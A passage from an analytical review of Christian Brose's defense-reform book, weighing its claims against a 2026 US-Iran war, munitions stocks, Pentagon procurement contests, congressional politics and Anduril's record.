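An undated 2026 assessment by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, compares the book with the American campaign against Iran. The centre's analysts conclude that Brose was right about the vulnerability of older platforms and the value of cheap drones, but wrong about what would limit American forces.

Their main evidence on platforms is a congressional count of 42 American aircraft lost or damaged in 40 days. The list includes an F-15E fighter shot down over Iran and tankers destroyed on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The tankers fit Brose's argument well. However, 24 of the 42 aircraft were uncrewed MQ-9 Reaper drones. Brose could reply that a Reaper is also expensive and needs a large crew on the ground. So the count supports his case against costly, slowly replaced aircraft better than a case against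 crewed ones. It also doesn't show how dangerous flying was, because that depends on the number of missions flown.

The carriers came through unharmed, but the war barely tested them. *Supercarrier Paradox* (Buckby 2026) says Iran never seriously tried to hit one and lacked the surveillance network to track ships far out at sea. China has much better sensors and missiles. American ships also kept their distance. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a 2026 commentary by Mark Cancian and Chris Park for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that none of the warships that carry the Navy's main air-defense missiles operated inside the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire. They may have stayed out because the Navy was cautious, or because it could strike Iran from the Arabian Sea.

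Iran's cheap drones had more effect. According to the Al Habtoor analysts, Iran launched more than 2,000 Shahed attack drones in the opening days, and the defenders sometimes used interceptors worth millions of dollars against drones worth thousands. The United States also used a cheap attack drone, the $55,000 LUCAS, in combat for the first time. Brose was not very impressed that his country had reverse-engineered a Shahed, and called it a victory for "Iranian innovation and American copying". Iran's drones had targets close to home, including bases, ports and shipping, so their success does not resolve Wills's doubts about the Pacific.

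Brose claims that American forces in the war fired "eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks". The claim needs checking because Anduril sells a cheaper alternative. In *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, Park cites a *Washington Post* report that the Navy fired more than 850 in the first four weeks. In a later commentary, partly funded by the Smith Richardson Foundation, Cancian and Park calculate that the Pentagon had ordered an average of 86 a year over the previous decade. At that rate, 850 missiles equal almost ten years of orders. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Operation Epic Fury and the Tomahawk Shortage* puts production at roughly 90 a year, which makes 850 missiles a little over nine years of production.

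Brose's figure is therefore right if "production" means what the Pentagon has usually bought. Cancian and Park put the recent production rate higher, at somewhat under 200 a year. At 200 a year, the same missiles would take a little over four years to make. They expect the stock to return to its prewar level in late 2030.

Their figures also complicate Brose's explanation. He blames designs that make the weapons slow and difficult to build, whereas Cancian and Park say Tomahawk production is low because past orders were small. The JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, is also an advanced weapon, but the Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade. American forces fired more than 1,100 of them at Iran, and Cancian and Park expect the stock to recover within about a year. Steady orders can evidently achieve some of what Brose wants from new designs, but the missiles are still expensive.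 A Tomahawk costs $3.6 million, as much as 65 LUCAS drones, although the two do different jobs. Brose also accepts part of Cancian and Park's explanation, since he told the Hoover Institution that Pentagon leaders had long cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft.

The shortage matters most for a war with China, as Cancian said in Military Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (2026). A commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, calls the harm to other regions a "second-theatre tax". For example, the Al Habtoor analysts note that the United States moved Patriot and THAAD missile-defense batteries out of South Korea to defend the Gulf, despite Seoul's public objections.

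They also found that moving weapons was as much of a problem as making them. Destroyers cannot reload their missile tubes at sea, so empty ships had to sail thousands of miles to rearm. Because the Gulf bases were vulnerable, supplies had to go through Diego Garcia, a remote island in the Indian Ocean. These findings strongly support White, who had asked how Brose would supply and defend his forward forces. The analysts go too far when they say Brose's model barely accounts for manufacturing, since the book calls for factories that could "rapidly generate vast quantities of replacement forces". Brose saw that the United States would need far more weapons, but he gave much less thought to delivering them to its forces.

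Iran also adapted in a way the book's reviewers had hardly discussed. Huminski had worried that an enemy would break into the American network, but Iran mostly avoided the network and instead mined and blockaded the Strait of Hormuz and attacked oil and gas facilities in neighboring countries. Oil prices swung between about $77 and $119 a barrel, and countries as far away as the Philippines and Vietnam faced fuel emergencies. The fast targeting that Maven made possible did not prevent this. When the Hoover Institution's interviewer asked about the strait, Brose said he did not know whether more strikes could have reopened it.

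## Start-ups, Pentagon buying and Congress

Brose's third claim is that the Pentagon can build the new force by changing what it pays for. He told Clark in 2020 that the country had mostly got what it paid for and would need different incentives to get a different result. According to Hammes, Brose would have the Pentagon start by reserving 5 percent of its budget for innovation. It would then define specific military problems, put senior leaders in charge of them, and let government laboratories, the armed services, established contractors and start-ups compete to solve them. Judges would assess whether each entry made the kill chain faster, more accurate and more effective.

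The contests would take place every year. Suppose the problem is defending an air base against a large missile attack. One company might bring a cheap interceptor and another a set of decoys. The Pentagon would test both under realistic conditions and quickly buy large numbers of whichever worked better. The loser could return the next year with an improved version. Brose expects companies to invest their own money once they see orders of that size.

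Brose objects to the Pentagon's current buying method because it relies on prediction. In *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, Blank (2020) records him telling a class that the Pentagon tries to predict the world ten to thirty years ahead, writes requirements to match, and often receives something irrelevant. Brose joked to Clark that if he had written the requirements for his own phone, he would now own the best flip phone in America.

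### Private money and the $6 billion radio

The radio program at the start of Wong's review is good evidence that privately funded development can work better. The Pentagon lost $6 billion on the program, about twice what the Air Force spent to develop and buy the Predator, the drone that began the era of drone warfare. Harris developed its own radio, the PRC-117G, for $200 million and had it working by 2008. Its managers had foreseen how hard the official program would be, and they could ignore the Pentagon's acquisition rules while developing their radio.

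But Harris was an established contractor. Keller (2020) notes that it is now L3Harris, one of the country's largest defense companies. It could afford to build a radio before it had an order, which few start-ups can afford to do. The case supports buying finished products from companies that have taken the risk themselves, whether they are new or established.

The amount of risk companies will take depends on profit. Brose complained to Clark that Pentagon officials would rather pay $1 billion for a product that earns industry a 2.5 percent profit than $400 million for one that earns it 20 percent. Under the second deal, the company would earn $80 million instead of $25 million, and taxpayers would save $600 million.

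The size of the order matters as well, because a contest for a small order would attract few serious entries. Suppose a company spends $200 million, as Harris did, on a product with a one-in-four chance of winning a contest. If its profit before subtracting the $200 million is 20 percent of sales, it needs a $4 billion order to break even on average (0.25 × 0.20 × $4 billion = $200 million). If that profit is 2.5 percent of sales, it needs a $32 billion order.

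Clark pointed out that venture capital investors are used to making ten or twenty times their money. Brose admitted that military work would never pay as well as commercial software, but he thought steady buying would still bring in more companies and engineers. He also accepted that yearly contests work only if the Pentagon can replace the products it buys. If last year's winner controls the software everything else plugs into, a better rival can't easily take its place. Brose wanted the government to define the interfaces and standards, and companies to build the rest.

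### From prototype to large order

In The Strategy Bridge, White says that Brose preaches Silicon Valley's "start-up gospel" of constant revision and communication but never explains how to get from the problem to the solution. White argues that defense reform is a political challenge as well as a bureaucratic one, and that reformers need a clear idea that can hold their supporters together against resistance. He thinks Brose offers only a different list of things to buy, justified by fear.

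White's criticism of the buying plan is too harsh, because a reserved fund and a yearly contest are more definite proposals than he allows. He has a better case about what happens after the contest. Start-ups often win a small contract for a prototype and then wait years for a large order that may never come, a gap known as the valley of death. A panel that advises the Pentagon reported in 2023 that the department had no repeatable way to get new companies across it. The Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* repeated that conclusion in 2025, almost five years after Brose's book.

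Reserving money for innovation doesn't guarantee that new companies will get it. Kirchhoff (2023) found that a Pentagon office running a new fund for emerging technologies had recently given only one of ten awards to a company backed by venture capital. The other winners may have had better proposals. Still, a much larger fund could go to companies that already know how to deal with the Pentagon.

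### Congress and the older programs

Hammes ends his review by objecting that Brose does not suggest how to change the incentives that lead Congress to support legacy systems. He says no solution can succeed unless those incentives change.

Sukman reports that Brose warns against basing purchases purely on the economic interests of states and congressional districts. According to Zakheim's essay in The National Interest, Brose also regrets that so few members of Congress have served in the military or studied computer science. Members with that background might ask better questions at briefings, but they would still lose votes if a shipyard in their district closed, even if they understood how vulnerable its old ship designs were to missiles.

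The problem is also much older than Silicon Valley. Paul Ignatius (2020), in *On Military Innovation, the More Things Change*, recalls his time as the Army's procurement secretary in the early 1960s. The Army preferred its own M-14 rifle to the AR-15, a lighter rifle by an outside designer, and an Army inspector general reported that the Army had rigged the tests. An M-14 manufacturer offered to make the gun in West Virginia, where President Kennedy had campaigned successfully, and sent a congressional delegation to Ignatius's office to argue for it. But a congressional investigation also helped expose the rigging, and a version of the AR-15 eventually became the Army's standard rifle.

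Congress would have to provide the money for Brose's fund. Zakheim repeats that Congress lets the Pentagon move less than 1 percent of its budget between programs. A defense secretary therefore couldn't create a 5 percent fund by shifting money. Members who already worry about "slush funds" would have to approve almost $40 billion before anyone could tell them what it would buy. This is hard to reconcile with Brose's statement, which Hammes quotes, that leaders have "all of the flexibility and authorities they need". Brose is more convincing about how officials write contracts than about where they find the money.

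However, new companies can win support in Congress the way older ones have, by creating jobs in members' districts. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, reports that Anduril's $1 billion factory in Ohio is expected to add 4,000 jobs, which gives Ohio's representatives a reason to support robotic aircraft. This may be the most realistic answer to Hammes, because it would help new systems get money without making anyone give up the old ones. In a few years, though, the same representatives would also have a reason to protect Anduril's aircraft from the winner of the next contest.

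In a later ChinaTalk interview, *Serious or Not*, Brose complained that Congress had failed to agree on a defense budget, which left the Pentagon on the previous year's spending plan for a full year. This meant officials could hold a contest and then be unable to buy the winner. Brose said the country had made progress since he wrote the book but was still not "serious", a word he reserves for those who move money and change programs.

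### Who would make the change?

In his Modern War Institute review, Lynch asks why Brose's plan would produce different results. Brose describes officials, politicians and contractors as hardworking people trying to do the right thing, and he recommends working within the system instead of replacing it. In an August 2020 Washington Technology interview, *Speeding up the military's 'kill chain'*, he spread responsibility across Pentagon leaders, Congress, industry and the armed services. Lynch compares this to Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody". He does not see what would change if nobody is to blame and the system stays.

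One of his examples is General Mark Milley, who as head of the Army publicly attacked its slow process for choosing a pistol. Milley's spokesperson then announced that the Army would keep following the process. Zakheim adds, citing the book, that the Pentagon spent two years and $17 million testing a pistol.

Brose can reply that the same people will behave differently if they are rewarded for different things. A program manager usually changes jobs after two or three years. He has good reason to be careful, because a failure now goes on his record and a success that comes after he leaves does little for his career. But somebody has to change the rewards, and Brose says that the people in charge rarely use their authority. Lynch's question then applies to them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Brose praised the Army's secretary and chief of staff for cutting old equipment and reorganizing how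 the service buys. He also admitted that reforms often fail to outlast the leaders who make them, which is close to Lynch's point.

Zakheim, the Pentagon's comptroller, or chief financial officer, from 2001 to 2004, defends Brose from experience. In November 2001 the head of Pentagon research asked him for less than $100 million to finish a weapon for driving fighters out of Afghan caves. It had been in development for several years because of what Zakheim calls bureaucratic indifference. He moved the money, and troops were using the weapon by the following spring. At about the same time he found money for a hypersonic missile, but when he reviewed the book nearly twenty years later, the United States still had no hypersonic weapon in service. His freedom to move money helped with the cave weapon because it was almost ready, but it couldn't replace the years of engineering that the missile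 still needed.

Zakheim's additions to Brose's plan are mostly about managers. He would promote them partly for taking risks, tolerate failed experiments, and keep good managers in their jobs longer. His examples are Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear program for decades, and Wayne Meyer, who stayed with the Aegis air-defense system as he rose from captain to two-star admiral. These proposals answer Lynch better than anything in Brose's own plan, because they change what individual managers stand to gain or lose. But the evidence is selective, because people remember Rickover and Meyer for succeeding, and Zakheim doesn't look for managers who stayed just as long and failed.

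He also wants more freedom to move funds, especially for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that has bought from commercial technology companies since 2015. The unit could then move money from a disappointing project to a better one without going through the whole budget process. Zakheim concedes that Congress won't allow this, so his proposal faces Hammes's objection too. But Congress is not always the obstacle, since it forced the Navy to keep promoting Rickover.

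Former officials disagree about the five-year budget plans that Robert McNamara introduced in the 1960s. Brose thinks they lock in old technology. Ignatius, who worked for McNamara, says Brose misunderstands the plans, because their purpose was to show the full cost of a weapon before the Pentagon adopted it. Both may be right, since a plan can reveal costs and still be hard to change. When Zakheim suggested replacing some older programs in 1981, an Army general told him that "the program is locked in". But thousands of cheap drones also need storage, repairs and replacements, and the Pentagon would have to estimate those costs before choosing drones over a few expensive aircraft.

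### Testing and Future Combat Systems

Sukman worries about the opposite mistake, buying too quickly. Besides effects-based operations, he cites the Army's Future Combat Systems as a warning. In 2003, the Army began developing this family of light armored vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors, all linked by one network. Soldiers would rely on better information instead of heavy armor. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the program in 2009, partly because he thought its vehicles ignored the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. By then the Army had spent nearly $20 billion, and it got only a few pieces of the system.

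The Army's program is a fairer comparison with Brose's ideas than effects-based operations, since it also bet on robots and a network. But the Army tried to develop everything together from a single plan when much of the technology was immature. Yearly contests would avoid that mistake, because a drone that failed would set its maker back a year without delaying the other machines. The danger Sukman describes would return when the Pentagon placed a large order after one good performance. A company might also build a machine that was much better at winning the contest than at fighting.

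Brose wants testing, but someone other than the manufacturer has to judge the results. Defense One has reported that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. A department that chose its weapons through yearly contests would probably need more testing-oversight staff.

### Brose's commercial interest

Brose has been open about working for Anduril, which would benefit from his advice, and Clark introduced him as an executive there at the start of their interview. His job is a good reason to check his claims about cost and production, since he often describes things that Anduril sells, but it isn't evidence that his diagnosis is wrong. He heard the warnings about China as a Senate aide before he joined the company, and Zakheim and Ignatius tell similar stories about the Pentagon from their own careers. His contests would also be open to Anduril's competitors, including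 the large contractors he criticizes.

Brose's commercial interest matters more when judging his remedy, for which there is less independent evidence. He told ChinaTalk that the government understands its own problems but should rely on private companies as much as possible for solutions. He has a point, because many officials don't know what the latest technology can do. But a technology executive is unlikely to dwell on cases where the best solution is low-tech, such as putting more concrete around parked aircraft.

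Anduril's work for the Army could also put Brose's interest in conflict with his own plan. Ceder (2026) reports in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* that the company built a prototype of the system with Lattice, its proprietary operating system. The Army has now hired Anduril to continue work on the shared software foundation that other companies' applications will use. In 2020 Brose wanted the government to define the interfaces for this kind of software. Unless the Army defines them, Anduril could become as hard to replace as the older contractors.

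### Anduril in tests, in Ukraine and in production

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* reported setbacks with Anduril's weapons. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described two crashes that month in tests of the company's Altius drone, including one in which the drone fell 8,000 feet. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* mentions a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, that fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Several uncrewed boats also had to be towed to shore because of a software fault.

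The trouble in Ukraine was more serious because it happened in a war. Anduril has sent hundreds of drones there since 2022, including about 100 Altius drones in 2023 under a $40 million contract. That is about $400,000 each, although the contract may have covered more than the drones. Anduril says Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war against electronic jamming so intense that many drones hit their targets only 10 to 15 percent of the time. The company kept engineers in Ukraine and used Ukrainian advice to turn Ghost into Ghost X. It says the new version met higher standards there and in American jamming tests.

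Anduril says failure is part of development and accuses reporters of picking a few incidents from thousands of tests a year. It says engineers in one Altius trial found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, fixed it, and flew the drone two days later. It also says soldiers later used Ghost X successfully in the German exercise.

Much of this is reasonable. A crash on a test range may keep soldiers from later relying on a faulty drone, and two crashes are weak evidence of unreliability unless we know how many similar flights went well. But most of the reassuring figures come from the company. It says that an Army brigade with Ghost X "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it, which means little without an explanation of what was measured. Anduril also defends giving troops an "85 percent solution" now rather than a perfect one too late, but whether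 that is a good trade depends on what is missing. A drone that can do everything except resist jamming would be of little use against China.

The Pentagon has kept buying Anduril's weapons. Military Times reported in May 2026 that the Army would receive thousands of the company's Barracuda-500M cruise missiles. On July 27, Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first YFQ-44A, a robotic fighter for the Air Force, four months after production began. The model had passed its first live-fire test about two weeks earlier, although the missile was inert and the target simulated.

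On September 30 the Army awarded Anduril the command-system contract, which is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. So far the Army has committed $162.8 million, about 9 percent of that, and the rest is in options it can choose to use later. In a May exercise, the system had connected more than 2,500 devices during simulated cyber and electronic attacks. After another exercise in July, the Army said the system was ready for wider use.

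These contracts are good evidence for part of Brose's claim, because a company that didn't exist ten years earlier is now selling major systems to the Army and the Air Force. They are weaker evidence about start-ups in general, since few have Anduril's money or a president who once ran a Senate committee's staff. A contract also shows only that a customer thinks a weapon is worth buying. In Ukraine, which has been a harder test, Anduril's early drones did poorly, and the evidence for its claims about the later ones comes largely from the company itself. Brose has also promised ten times what the defense industry usually considers large-scale production, and one aircraft from the new factory is too little to judge that promise by.
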